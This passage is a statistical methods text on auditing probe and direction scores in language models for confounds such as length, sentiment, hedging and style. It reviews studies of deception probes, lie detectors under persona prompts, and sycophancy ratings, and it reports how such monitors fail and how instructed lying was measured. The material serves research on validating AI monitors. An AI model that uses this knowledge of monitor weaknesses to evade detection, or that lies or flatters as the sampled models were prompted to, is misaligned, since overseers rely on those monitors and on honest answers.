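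Removing only part of a nuisance effect can also leave a misleading correlation. Suppose again that length supplies half the variance of S and half the variance of C, which are otherwise unrelated, and that each flexible model recovers only half of the length effect. A quarter of the shared covariance remains, and the adjusted correlation is about .20. Ordinary regression on log length would have given zero if the effect was a straight line, and .21 if it levelled off at the average. The flexible method would therefore do much worse than ordinary regression in the first case and about the same in the second.

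With fewer than about 100 texts, it seems better to use log length and perhaps one additional term, such as a square or a single knot, chosen before seeing the results. With several hundred, splines or an additive model are practical. Forests and similar methods make most sense with thousands of texts or many nuisance variables. Held-out R² can help identify problems with each nuisance model. If a flexible model predicts the score from length worse on new texts than a straight line does, its adjustment is probably worse too.

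### Slopes that differ between datasets

Pooling two datasets can hide a length effect completely. Suppose S and C each rise by .5 standard deviations for every standard deviation of log length in one dataset, each fall by .5 in the other, and are otherwise unrelated. Length produces a correlation of .25 between S and C in both datasets, but if the datasets are equally large and have the same average length, the pooled slope on length is zero and adjusting for length removes none of the correlation. Fitting a separate intercept and length slope for each dataset reduces the partial correlation to zero.

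The auditor can test whether each dataset needs its own length slope by adding products of length with the dataset indicators and testing them jointly. A nonsignificant result from two small datasets is weak evidence that the slopes are equal, so separate slopes are safer when there are enough texts.

The same problem arises when an auditor fits an adjustment on one dataset and uses it on another. Suppose the score rises by .4 per unit of log length L in the dataset used for fitting and by .1 in the new one. Subtracting .4L from the new scores leaves a slope of −.3, so the corrected score falls with length. If the honest texts in the new dataset are longer, the correction makes them look less honest.

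Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, state this as a lemma about activations. Let X_T be the table of surface features in the target dataset (the new one) and F_T the table of activations. B_S and B_T are the least-squares coefficients that predict activations from surface features in the source and target datasets. Adding and subtracting X_T B_T gives

F_T − X_T B_S = (F_T − X_T B_T) + X_T (B_T − B_S)

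The bracket on the left of the sum is the correct residual for the target dataset. The other term is an error that depends on the surface features, so the adjustment puts surface information back into the data it was supposed to clean. The lemma does not determine whether the error makes a probe worse, since it could cancel some other difference between the datasets.

### From GSM8K to MATH

Gulati and Wunder tested probes on three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model solved mathematics problems and then judged its own answers. The probe was a small neural network that predicted whether an answer was correct. Its inputs were activations from 32 attention heads, recorded just before the model gave its verdict. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

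They also built a probe adjusted for seven surface features of each solution: the numbers of characters, words, lines, digits and arithmetic symbols, whether it contained the answer marker "####", and the log size of the final answer. They regressed the activations on these features in the training data and trained the adjusted probe on the residuals. A third detector used only the seven features.

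When training and test problems came from the same dataset, the adjustment lowered the AUROC by only .012 to .035. This is limited evidence against a shortcut because the adjustment was linear and the probe was not. As Gulati and Wunder acknowledge, the probe could still have used nonlinear effects of length.

The table shows how much AUROC each detector lost when they trained it on the other dataset instead of the one used for testing.

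| Training → test | Model | Raw probe | Adjusted probe | Surface features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K → MATH | Gemma 3 12B | .106 | .335 | .000 |
| GSM8K → MATH | Qwen2.5 7B | .125 | .249 | .030 |
| GSM8K → MATH | Llama 3.1 8B | .270 | .405 | .009 |
| MATH → GSM8K | Gemma 3 12B | .071 | .041 | .018 |
| MATH → GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B | .040 | .057 | .025 |
| MATH → GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | .055 | .062 | .025 |

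When transferred from GSM8K to MATH, the adjusted probe lost far more AUROC than the raw probe on all three models, and on Llama it fell to .448, below chance. From MATH to GSM8K, the two probes lost similar amounts, and on Gemma the adjusted probe lost less. The surface features alone predicted correctness almost as well after transfer as before, so their relation to correctness was fairly stable. The lemma concerns the features' relation to the activations, which can change even when their relation to correctness does not.

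Gulati and Wunder claim only that the adjustment may have made the shift worse. The GSM8K runs used 16-bit weights and allowed replies of up to 2,048 tokens, while the MATH runs used 8-bit weights and allowed up to 4,096, so dataset, precision and reply limit all changed together. They also trained the raw and adjusted probes separately and did not compute an interval for the difference between their losses. That difference is large from GSM8K to MATH (.124 to .229), so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is unknown.

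The answer marker could explain why the extra loss appeared in only one direction. GSM8K solutions normally end with the four hash signs, whereas the MATH prompt asked for a boxed answer. If 99% of the GSM8K solutions contained the marker, a solution without it would lie ten standard deviations below the mean on that feature, and the adjustment would multiply any error in the feature's coefficient by ten. The marker would be rare or absent in the MATH training data, so it could hardly affect an adjustment fitted there. This explanation is speculative, but repeating the transfer without that feature would test it. A routine check before reusing any adjustment should be whether the nuisance variables in the new texts fall within their range in the old ones.

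Refitting the adjustment on the target dataset removes the error term in the lemma. For direction scores, this means regressing the score on length in the new texts, which requires no concept labels. (For a fixed linear direction, adjusting the activations before projecting gives the same result.) However, if the honest texts are longer, a regression that omits the concept also removes part of the honesty effect. Labelling some of the target texts lets the auditor include the concept when estimating the length slope, which avoids that loss.

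## Choosing and measuring the nuisance variables

The adjustments so far assume that the auditor has picked the right nuisance variables and measured them exactly, but either assumption can fail. A sentiment classifier makes mistakes, so adjusting for its output leaves part of the effect of sentiment in the data. A variable such as response length may be a consequence of the concept, in which case adjusting for it removes part of the effect the auditor wants to measure.

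### What an imperfect measure leaves behind

Suppose a nuisance variable N, such as the true sentiment of a text, correlates .60 with the score and .70 with the concept, and nothing else connects the score to the concept. The raw correlation between the score and the concept is then .60 × .70 = .42, and adjusting for N would reduce it to zero. But the auditor has only N′, a classifier's estimate of sentiment, with a reliability of .70. Reliability is the share of a measure's variance that comes from the property being measured, and the rest is random error. It equals the squared correlation between N′ and N, so N′ correlates √.70 ≈ .837 with N.

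The error shrinks both of the nuisance's correlations by that factor, to .502 with the score and .586 with the concept. The partial correlation given N′ is

(.42 − .502 × .586) / √[(1 − .502²)(1 − .586²)] = .126 / .701 = .18

Texts with the same classifier output still differ in true sentiment, and the more positive ones among them have both higher scores and higher concept ratings. *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect* gives the general formula, here with α for the reliability of N′ and with correlations that refer to the true N:

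partial = (r_SC − α r_SN r_CN) / √[(1 − α r_SN²)(1 − α r_CN²)]

The table applies it to the example and adds the approximate chance that a 5% test declares the false association significant.

| Reliability of N′ | Partial correlation | 100 texts | 500 texts | 5,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | .00 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| .9 | .07 | 10% | 33% | over 99% |
| .8 | .13 | 24% | 82% | over 99% |
| .7 | .18 | 43% | 98% | over 99% |
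| .4 | .30 | 87% | over 99% | over 99% |

With 500 texts and a sample partial correlation of .18, p is below .0001. A larger sample makes a false positive more likely, because the estimate converges to .18 instead of zero.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which rise together on hot days. Across 120 simulated days, the two correlated at .49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −.02, but controlling for people's ratings of the heat, with a reliability of .40, left a partial correlation of .33 (p < .001). When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, 92% of the runs gave a spurious partial correlation. They consider .40 fairly typical of a single questionnaire item in psychology.

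Westfall and Yarkoni also calculated error rates for settings closer to a large audit. With 30,000 cases and a confounder that correlated only .2 with both the predictor and the outcome, a 5% test gave a false positive 25% of the time at a reliability of .8, and 76% of the time at .4. Reporting estimates instead of p-values doesn't avoid the problem. In their example with a true partial correlation of .01, reliabilities of .4 and 100 cases, the average estimate was .22, and 95% of the estimates fell between .02 and .40.

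For a concept rating of fixed quality, a better measure of the nuisance always reduces the false association. The false positive rate they found was nonetheless highest at moderate reliabilities, typically between .3 and .7, and fell towards 5% at both extremes. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, traced this peak to the assumption that the predictor and the confounder are equally reliable. In the example above, if the concept rating is as noisy as the classifier, the false partial correlation is .12 when both reliabilities are .1, .18 when they are .4, and .14 when they are .7. It is low at .1 only because such a noisy concept rating hardly correlates with anything. Zoh and colleagues suggest that money spent on measuring a nuisance variable may sometimes do more good than money spent on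 measuring the variable of interest.

### Classifiers, counts and judges

A classifier's accuracy overstates how well its output works as a covariate. If half of the texts are positive and a classifier labels 90% of each class correctly, its output correlates 2 × .90 − 1 = .80 with the true label, which is a reliability of .64. Adjusting for that output in the example would leave a false partial correlation of .21, and even a classifier with 95% accuracy would leave .12.

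A count of bullet points is perfectly repeatable, but it omits headings, tables and bold type. If the direction responds to formatting in general, the bullet count is a noisy measure of formatting, and adding the other counts to the regression is better than using one count and assuming that it has no error. Similarly, a token count measures length exactly but measures only roughly how much a text elaborates, and the direction might respond to elaboration.

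Auditors increasingly use language models to rate both the concept and the nuisances. These ratings contain error because judge models differ from one another and because the same model can rate the same text differently on repeated votes. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy, in eight Gemini models. Four judge models each scored 1,200 of the responses three times on a 1-to-5 scale. Differences between responses accounted for 67.2% of the variance in the votes. Differences between judges accounted for roughly half of the rest, and inconsistency within judges for the other half. These figures imply a reliability of about .75 for the average of three votes from one judge and about .92 for the average of three votes from each of the four judges.

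Agreement among judges doesn't show that they measure the intended property. Keough's main judge was highly consistent with itself, but its severity scores correlated only .23 with human ratings on 73 responses. The human ratings were weak evidence too, because the five raters were the author, three family members and an acquaintance, and they agreed poorly on severity.

### Corrections that use reliability

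An auditor who knows the reliability can correct for it. In the equations for the standardized weights, the 1 that multiplies β_N is the variance of N′. Only .70 of that variance is real, so the auditor replaces the 1 with .70:

β_C + .586 β_N = .42

.586 β_C + .70 β_N = .502

The solution is β_C = 0 and β_N = .717. Without the correction, the weights would be .19 and .39.

Regression calibration, which Zoh and colleagues describe as the usual method in nutrition research, requires a better measure for some of the texts. The auditor might collect careful human sentiment ratings for 200 texts, learn to predict them from the classifier output and the concept rating, and use the predictions as the covariate for all the texts. The concept rating must be included because predictions from the classifier output alone would only rescale that output, and the concept would keep its false weight of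 .19. The interval should come from a bootstrap that repeats both the calibration and the main regression.

When the reliability is unknown, the auditor can ask how low it would have to be to explain away the result. The corrected association reaches zero when

α = r_SN′ × r_CN′ / r_SC

In the constructed example, with length as the only nuisance, this threshold is .55 × .50 / .60 = .46. If log length captures less than 46% of the variance of the property that matters, such as elaboration, that property could account for the whole association between score and concept. If log length captures 70% of that variance, a reliability of .70, the partial correlation would be .34 instead of .449.

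Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which jointly estimate the error in each measure and the relations between the true variables. The model can estimate reliability if a property has several measures, but if it has only one, the analyst assumes a reliability and repeats the analysis over a range of values. In Westfall and Yarkoni's personality data, agreeableness scores from two questionnaires each predicted drug use beyond the other only if both reliabilities were at least .92. The estimated reliabilities were .73 and .79, so the data did not support treating the two as separate traits.

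The corrections require more texts, because a noisy covariate leaves it unclear how much to adjust. This table shows roughly how many cases Westfall and Yarkoni needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation when the covariate and predictor were strongly related.

| True partial correlation | Reliability 1.0 | Reliability .8 | Reliability .4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .3 | 80 | 180 | 1,200 |
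| .2 | 200 | 400 | 2,300 |

All these methods assume that the measurement error is unrelated to the concept and the score. A sentiment classifier that treats "sorry" and "cannot" as negative violates this assumption when the concept is refusal. Suppose the score correlates .60 with refusal and is unrelated to sentiment, while the classifier's output correlates .50 with refusal because of those words. The output then correlates .30 with the score, and an auditor would report that sentiment explains 9% of the score's variance when it explains none. Adding the refusal label to the regression would reduce the classifier's weight to zero.

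### Good and bad controls

A perfectly measured variable can still be the wrong one to adjust for. This can't be determined from the correlations, just as the order of entry in a hierarchical regression can't be. Zoh and colleagues point out that the significance test is the same for a confounder, a mediator and a merely correlated predictor.

In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020) use a series of small causal diagrams to work out when adding a variable to a regression brings the estimate closer to the average causal effect of X on Y. In an audit, X is usually the concept and Y the score.

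| Role of the variable | Causal structure | Result of adjusting for it |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder | Affects both the concept and the score | Removes a false association |
| Mediator | The concept affects it, and it affects the score | Removes part of the concept's effect |
| Collider | The concept and the score, or their hidden causes, both affect it | Creates a false association |
| Proxy for the concept | A sign or second measure of the concept | Reduces precision, and may take over part of the concept's weight |

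The auditor can block a confounding path without measuring the common cause. If the source of a text affects its honesty, and affects the score only through formatting, adjusting for formatting is enough.

Colliders are easy to overlook because selecting texts has the same effect as adjusting for a variable. Suppose a collection contains only transcripts that either a reviewer or the direction score flagged as dishonest. Transcripts that the reviewer considered honest must then have high scores, so the reviewer's flags and the scores are negatively related within the collection even if they are unrelated in general. In a regression, adjusting for a variable that correlates .50 with each of two uncorrelated variables produces a partial correlation of −.25 / .75 = −.33 between them.

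Whether a proxy does harm depends on how well the auditor has measured the concept. If C is exact and correlates .60 with the score, adding a proxy that correlates .90 with C leaves C's weight at .60, but the partial correlation drops to .31 and the standard error grows. If instead C is one rater's honesty score and the proxy is another rater's, and each correlates .60 with the direction score and they correlate .70 with each other, both weights are .35. With enough texts, both are significant, and if the second rating were labeled "politeness", the auditor might conclude that the direction tracks two separate properties. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often two measures of a single property would both have significant weights. With reliabilities of .8, a correlation of .5 between the property and the outcome, and 300 cases, this happened more than 65% of the time.

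A common rule is to adjust for everything that precedes the treatment, which in an audit means everything settled before the concept enters the text. Cinelli and colleagues show two ways this can go wrong. One is adjusting for a variable that affects the concept but not the score. Suppose an instruction correlates .60 with honesty, an unmeasured topic correlates .50 with both honesty and the score, and honesty has no effect on the score. The regression gives honesty a false weight of .25 without the instruction and .25 / .64 = .39 with it. Adjusting for the instruction removes variation in honesty that had nothing to do with the topic, so the topic accounts for more of what remains.

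The other case, M-bias, involves a variable with two hidden causes, one of which also affects the concept and the other the score. For example, prompt length might depend on the annotator, who also assigns the honesty labels, and on the topic, which also affects the score. Adjusting for length then correlates annotator with topic, which creates a false partial correlation between the labels and the score. If every path has a strength of .50, that correlation is only −.07, so M-bias seems a smaller worry than leaving out a real confounder.

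Variables that affect only the score are useful to include because they remove unrelated variation from the score without biasing the estimate. In the constructed example, formatting removed a little of this variation once length was in the regression.

Cinelli and colleagues classify a mediator as a bad control because their target is the total effect, but an audit may have a different target. If a monitor has to recognize honesty in texts of any length, the auditor wants to know whether the score follows honesty at a fixed length, even when honesty made the texts longer. Adjusting for length is then reasonable, provided that no hidden variable affects both length and the score. The report should state which effect it estimates.

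### Sentiment and a refusal direction

Researchers often build refusal directions from harmful and harmless instructions. If the concept is whether the model refuses, it makes sense to adjust for the sentiment of the instruction as a possible confounder, because hostile wording could make a refusal more likely and also affect the score directly.

If the concept is the harmfulness of the request, sentiment is closer to a mediator, since a request to hurt somebody sounds negative because of what it asks for. Adjusting for sentiment would show whether the direction responds to harm beyond negative wording, but it would understate the total response to harm. Including cheerful harmful requests and grim harmless ones, such as a question about coping with a death, would reduce the correlation between harm and sentiment.

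Response sentiment is a poor control in either case. Refusals typically contain apologies and negative phrases, so sentiment is largely another sign that the model refused.

### Hedging and a deception direction

Hedging words such as "might" and "possibly" could have any of the four roles. A model that intends to mislead may hedge to avoid an outright lie, in which case hedging is a mediator. If annotators treat vague answers as deceptive, hedging is part of the label and therefore a proxy.

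The model's uncertainty on difficult questions is a confounder. A model that doesn't know the answer hedges more and makes more false statements, which an annotator may label deceptive. Its uncertainty may also change the score. Hedging is a noisy measure of uncertainty, so adjusting for it removes only part of the confounding. Variation across the model's repeated answers to the same question might be a better measure.

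Hedging becomes a collider if the researcher randomly instructs the model to be honest or deceptive. Suppose the instruction has no effect on the score. Uncertainty correlates .50 with the score, and hedging correlates .50 with both the instruction and uncertainty. The instruction and the score are uncorrelated, but adjusting for hedging produces a partial correlation of −.15 between them. Random assignment removes any confounding of the instruction, so an auditor who wants its total effect should leave hedging out of the regression.

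### Length and sycophancy

For a sycophancy direction, the role of response length depends partly on where the auditor reads the activations. If the score comes from the last token of the prompt, the response doesn't exist yet, so its length cannot have affected the score, though the model's state at that point may affect how long the response will be. If the score is an average over the response tokens, length can affect it directly.

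Whether to treat length as a nuisance variable also depends on how length and sycophancy are connected in the texts. Judges may rate longer answers as more sycophantic, or flattery may take more words. Keough's study of Gemini raises this question but can't settle it. The study covers judges' ratings of behaviour and includes no activations, so it provides no evidence about whether any direction responds to length.

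Across the 1,200 responses, the rank correlation between length and the sycophancy rating was +.178. Within the seven prompt categories, it reached +.548 for claims of authority and +.510 for requests for help with unethical acts, and it was positive in four of the other five. For prompts that demanded praise of the user's intellect or abilities, it was −.163, because the most sycophantic answers were short and effusive. Keough takes this negative correlation as evidence against a pure length bias in the judges, since such a bias would make the correlation positive in every category.

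The argument shows that bias isn't the only influence on the ratings, but there could still be a modest bias that a stronger opposite pattern in one category outweighs. The largest correlations also have a simple explanation, since a model can refuse an unethical request in a sentence but needs paragraphs to go along with it. Length would then be a result of sycophancy, and adjusting for length would remove a real difference.

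The system prompt may also confound the correlations. Keough's sample mixes responses written under three system prompts, one of which asked for written reasoning before the answer. These prompts strongly affected the sycophancy ratings and may well have changed the length. Correlations within each combination of category and system prompt would be easier to interpret. Keough recommends holding length fixed by construction, which an auditor could do by writing short and long versions of both sycophantic and candid answers.

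### A case for leaving length alone

In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) argues against adjusting for length. Dadfar asked models to write 1,000 numbered observations of their own processing and invent words for what they noticed, then tested whether those words matched statistics of the activations. In 50 runs of Llama 3.1 70B, the number of "loop" words, such as "recursive" and "circular", had a correlation of .44 with how closely the size of each token's activation vector followed the size of the previous token's.

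The word counts are raw totals. Dadfar did not partial out text length, arguing that deeper self-examination causes a model to produce both more text and more introspective words.

The claim is that a word count tracks an activation statistic. Run length can confound this correlation because a longer run has more opportunities to use any word, and its length can also change the statistic. Length may also be a consequence of self-examination. That would be a good reason not to control for it if the question were how self-examination affects vocabulary, but length can still be a common cause of the two variables correlated here.

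In Dadfar's results, length matters for some of the statistics. The count of the word "the" correlated .65 with one measure of slow oscillations in the activations, more strongly than any introspective word did. In Qwen 2.5 32B, a correlation of .45 between "resonance" words and a similar measure fell to −.04 after Dadfar adjusted for length by dividing the measure by the number of tokens, and Dadfar reports the pairing as a null result. Two other Qwen correlations hardly changed, moving from .62 to .60 and from .58 to .59, so length does not explain every correlation.

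The "loop" result has no such check. Dadfar compares it with 25 texts about roller coasters, knitting and similar subjects, which were longer and contained about nine times as many loop words. The correlation in these texts was .05, and Dadfar argues that a length effect would have appeared there. But a correlation depends on how much length varies between runs, not on average length. With only 25 texts, the interval around .05 is also wide, from −.35 to .44, and the difference from the "loop" result's correlation of .44 is not significant (p ≈ .10).

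The count of the word "pull", the prompt's name for one numbered observation, correlated .40 with the same statistic and probably reflects how many observations a run contained. If it correlated .50 with the count of loop words, holding it fixed would reduce the loop-word correlation from .44 to about .30. The association might well survive, but the paper does not report the correlation between the two counts, which is needed to check.

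Dadfar does control for length in a different pairing, between "surge" words and the largest activation in the run. In 25 descriptive texts, the raw correlation was .60 and the partial correlation was .58, with an interval of about .23 to .80, so length explains almost none of that association. This is little evidence about the loop words, which involve another statistic and another kind of text, and Dadfar does not regard the surge pairing as specific to self-examination. But it shows that the adjustment was easy to make. Reporting the raw and partial correlations for every pairing would have let readers who disagree about the causal role of length draw their own conclusions.

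The study also includes a direction score, based on the difference of means between uses of the word "glint" in self-examination and in descriptions of scenery. Dadfar compared the scores of introspective and other prompts on new data using Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages in standard deviations. The value of d was 8.87 with 10 prompts and 4.27 with 40. Dadfar attributes the drop to the small first sample, which probably explains only part of it. If the true value were 4.27 and the scores were normal, a pilot of that size would give a d of 8.87 or more only about 2% of the time. The larger set also had more diverse prompts, which would lower d by increasing the spread within each group.

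Even 4.27 is a very large separation, but the one prompt that fell in the overlap between the groups, a question about CPU architecture, suggests a nuisance variable. Dadfar says it scored high because it used the word "processing" often, and the introspective prompts also ask about processing. Counting that word and closely related words in all 40 prompts, and adding the count to the regression, would test whether the direction responds to self-examination or to computing vocabulary.

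## What an adjusted association and leftover variance allow one to conclude

In the constructed example, the score has a partial correlation of .453 with the concept after controlling for length and amount of formatting, and those two nuisances leave .6875 of the score's variance unexplained. These figures alone do not establish that the direction measures the concept or that the model uses the direction, because both claims depend on premises that a regression cannot test. The same is true of the claim that a direction detects only nuisances because its association with the concept disappeared after adjustment.

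### "The association survives adjustment, so the direction measures the concept"

This conclusion requires a complete list of nuisance variables, good measures of them, a regression that fits the shape of their effects, and texts that were not used to build the direction. Held-out texts and residual plots can test some of these requirements, but the regression output cannot reveal a nuisance variable that the auditor never thought of.

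*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) ruled out one nuisance but not another. Kumar trained deception probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Earlier work had found that a model's next-token probabilities are more spread out (have higher entropy) when it lies, so a probe might succeed by detecting entropy. Adjusting for entropy never lowered the AUROC by more than .004 in 12 combinations of model and dataset. Kumar had decided in advance to accept the entropy explanation only if the AUROC fell by more than .10.

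Entropy therefore does not explain why the probes separate the classes, but it may still affect the scores, since its correlation with them reached .454 in one combination. When two classes are far apart, a nuisance can move every score a little without changing the ranking, so the AUROC can be close to 1 even when the nuisance effect is sizeable.

Style was a more serious problem. Kumar's system prompts told the models to answer honestly or deceptively, which can change the style of an answer as well as its truth. The probes were nearly perfect on plain answers. When the models had to answer in one of eight styles, such as pirate, poetic or sarcastic, the average AUROC fell to .759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and .485 for the largest one. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data, and the probes reached .979 and .983 on the other four.

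Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the failure, but varied training data explains only part of the recovery. The largest model's probe scored .485 on the four styles in the first experiment and .921 on the same styles in the second, without any varied training. Kumar attributes that difference to the layer, which was 27 in the first experiment and 34 in the second. Varied training added another .062.

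Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" answers in the main dataset may not have been lies, because the model answered correctly despite being told to lie. In the largest model, the probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 on successful lies and .998 on these correct answers, which suggests that it detects the instruction to lie. No covariate could have separated lying from being told to lie, because the instruction completely determines the label. That probe's AUROC was only .147 on a dataset where models contradict their own beliefs, so it ranked most pairs of texts in the wrong order.

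von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built tests that break this kind of link. Three models answered factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 personas who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther. The system prompt again predicted the truth of each answer, and most earlier probes reached AUROCs of .86 to .94 on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers then placed the true and false answers under the same persona prompt. One probe fell from .862 to .438 and another from .901 to .328, while two others hardly changed.

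They also made three datasets in which true answers lack a property that usually accompanies truth. In one, the model had to put its answer in square brackets, but only the wrong answer had them. All but one of the earlier probes preferred the wrong answer, with AUROCs between .03 and .39. The exception reached .956 but scored 0 when truth conflicted with a persona's private belief. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests.

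Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe passed all three tests, which they acknowledge is unsurprising because they designed its training data to remove these nuisances. On Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" was also nearly perfect on the three tests, but it scored .171 when both answers were given under the persona prompt. Some nuisance outside the list must have caused this, so passing a test for every named nuisance does not show that the list is complete.

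The result also depends on how one defines a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say. A probe that tracked the active persona's beliefs would fail their persona tests even though it measured something meaningful. An auditor has to state which of these concepts the labels represent before a regression on them can support any claim.

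### How strong a hidden nuisance would have to be

An auditor who cannot rule out a hidden nuisance can calculate how strong it would have to be. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, provide the method, which describes the hidden nuisance with two shares of variance. For the constructed example, R_C² is the share it explains of the concept's variance left after length and formatting. R_S² is the share it explains of the score's variance left after the concept, length and formatting. Leaving the nuisance out of the regression can change the concept's weight by as much as

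√[R_S² × R_C² / (1 − R_C²)] × (SD of S left after C, L and F) / (SD of C left after L and F)

The bias is the hidden nuisance's weight in the full regression times the slope from regressing the nuisance on the concept. Each factor is a correlation times a ratio of standard deviations, and the nuisance's own scale cancels in the product. In the example, the two standard deviations are √.547 = .739 and √.75 = .866.

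The robustness value summarizes the result in one number, by assuming that the two shares are equal and solving for the value that brings the concept's weight to zero:

robustness value = ½ [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²], where f² = r² / (1 − r²)

Here r is the partial correlation between the score and the concept. In the example, r² is .205, f² is .258 and the robustness value is .39. A hidden nuisance would therefore have to explain about 39% of the remaining variance of both the score and the concept to remove the association. If the shares are unequal, a weaker link with one variable requires a stronger link with the other:

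| Share of the score's remaining variance | Share of the concept's remaining variance needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 72% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 39% | 39% |
| 100% | 20% |

The measured nuisances help to judge whether 39% is a lot. Length and formatting together explain 25% of the concept's variance and 15% of the variance in the score that the concept leaves unexplained. A hidden nuisance that explained the same shares of the variance still remaining in each would lower the concept's weight from .433 to .245, so it would have to be considerably stronger to remove the association. The *sensemakr* package for R and Stata (Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, 2024) computes formal bounds from such comparisons. These bounds are less useful when the labels come from prompts, because an instruction to lie can explain all of the label's variance.

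The 39% refers to the estimate and ignores sampling error. In a sample with exactly these correlations, a hidden nuisance could make the association nonsignificant by explaining only 15% of each remaining variance if there were 40 texts, 26% if there were 100, and 33% if there were 400.

The method also covers several hidden nuisances at once and, according to Cinelli and Hazlett, nuisances with nonlinear effects. It covers a badly measured nuisance too, because the true property behind the measure is partly hidden. In the earlier example where adjusting for a noisy sentiment classifier left a false partial correlation of .18, the robustness value is only 17%. But the method doesn't protect against a direction that fits chance features of its training texts. The pure-noise direction that correlated .995 with the labels of its 40 training texts would have a robustness value of 99%.

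### "The variance nuisances leave is concept signal"

The concept accounts for .141 of the .6875 that length and formatting leave, or about a fifth. The other .547 can include several things:

- effects of nuisances that nobody measured, such as topic, dialect or the framing of the prompt
- effects of length and formatting that a straight line or a crude count missed
- other concepts that overlap with the direction, such as politeness in the case of an honesty direction
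- parts of the concept that the rating failed to capture
- variation from incidental wording, such as the last token of the text

If a direction's scores were pure noise, the nuisances would explain none of their variance. A large leftover variance is therefore not evidence that a direction is meaningful.

The leftover .6875 does not set an upper limit on the concept's contribution either, because it excludes the .219 that the concept shares with length and formatting. Some or all of that .219 may be due to the concept, depending on the causal order. The share that the concept explains beyond length and formatting could also be larger than .141 if the rating is noisy. With a reliability of .70, the true concept would explain .235.

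Paraphrases can help break down the leftover variance of .547. Suppose the auditor writes two versions of each text with the same concept rating, length and formatting, and the two versions' scores correlate at .80. About .20 of the variance then comes from incidental wording. The remaining .347 comes from unidentified stable properties of the texts, which are worth looking for. Reading the texts with the largest positive and negative residuals is an easy way to start.

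### "The association vanished, so the direction is only a nuisance detector"

An association can also lose significance after adjustment even if the direction responds only to the intended concept. Suppose a direction responds only to honesty, and its score correlates .60 with an honesty rating. Honesty and length correlate .90 in these texts, so the score correlates .54 with length. After adjusting for length, the partial correlation between score and honesty is .31, which an audit of 40 texts would find significant only about half the time.

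If the honesty rating has a reliability of .80, the chance of a significant result falls to about 24%. Length then gets a slightly larger weight than honesty (.31 against .29), although length has no effect on the score. Adjusting for a consequence of honesty can distort the estimates in a similar way.

A nonsignificant result can't establish that the association is gone. The auditor should decide in advance which partial correlations are too small to matter and check that the whole confidence interval falls inside that range. It takes about 275 texts or more for a 90% interval to fit between −.10 and .10, even when the estimate is exactly zero and there are only two controls.

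Calling the direction a nuisance detector requires direct evidence that the score responds to the nuisance. Devbunova provided such evidence by rewriting ordinary prompts in benchmark format.

### Editing only the nuisance

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, used edits of this kind to compare equally accurate probes. Accuracy doesn't show whether a score also responds to a nuisance. Suppose the concept T and the nuisance N are each 0 or 1, and one probe's score is T while another's is T + .5N. T + .5N is at least 1 for every text with the concept and at most .5 for every text without it, so both scores have an AUROC of 1. But only T + .5N changes when an edit changes N but not T.

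Klein tested four pairs of concept and nuisance on two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For restaurant reviews, the concept was the opinion of the service and the nuisance was the opinion of the food. For short biographies, the concept was whether the person was a surgeon or a nurse, and the nuisance was gender. The other two pairs used Amazon reviews, with negative sentiment as the concept and either negation or first-person wording as the nuisance. In the main condition, concept and nuisance agreed in 90% of the training texts.

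Klein built 70 linear scores from seven layers for each pair and model. These included differences of means, logistic regressions and partial least squares, which finds directions that covary with the label. People had already written the restaurant edits, and a language model wrote the others. Two further language-model checks removed edits that seemed to change the concept or damage the text, leaving 41% of the restaurant edits and 93% of the biography edits.

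Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in score when an edit changes only the nuisance, divided by the gap between the average scores of the two concept classes. A value of 0 means no average change, and 1 means an average change equal to that gap. The table gives the range of sensitivities among scores whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, meaning that the 90% interval for the difference lay within ±.01.

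| Concept | Nuisance | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of service | Opinion of food | .54 to .83 | .25 to .63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | .09 to .42 | .11 to .33 |
| Negative review | Negation | .03 to .12 | .02 to .11 |
| Negative review | First person | .11 to .22 | .06 to .25 |

On Qwen, a "service" score could move more than four fifths of the way to the other class when only the opinion of the food changed. The range for service scores is narrow in relative terms, but equally accurate biography scores differed almost fivefold. Replacing neutral words with synonyms hardly moved the scores, with median absolute changes of .01 to .06.

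Accuracy did not reliably predict sensitivity. Their rank correlation ranged from −.61 to +.38 across the eight combinations of pair and model. It was negative for the restaurant reviews, where more accurate scores tended to be less sensitive, and positive for the biographies. Editing the concept itself did not identify the selective scores either. All the restaurant scores with near-best accuracy responded strongly when the opinion of the service changed (.84 to 1.19), but their response to food ranged from −.10 to .89.

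The sensitivity came mainly from the training data. First-person wording is equally common in positive and negative reviews, but probes learned to rely on it when Klein made it agree with sentiment in 90% of the training texts. When concept and nuisance were uncorrelated in training, the average response nearly disappeared for three of the pairs but remained as high as .28 for the restaurant reviews on Qwen. For these reviews, the difference-of-means vectors for food and service have a cosine of .65 to .83, so balanced texts cannot fully separate them. This is the overlap between c and ℓ in the linear picture of activations.

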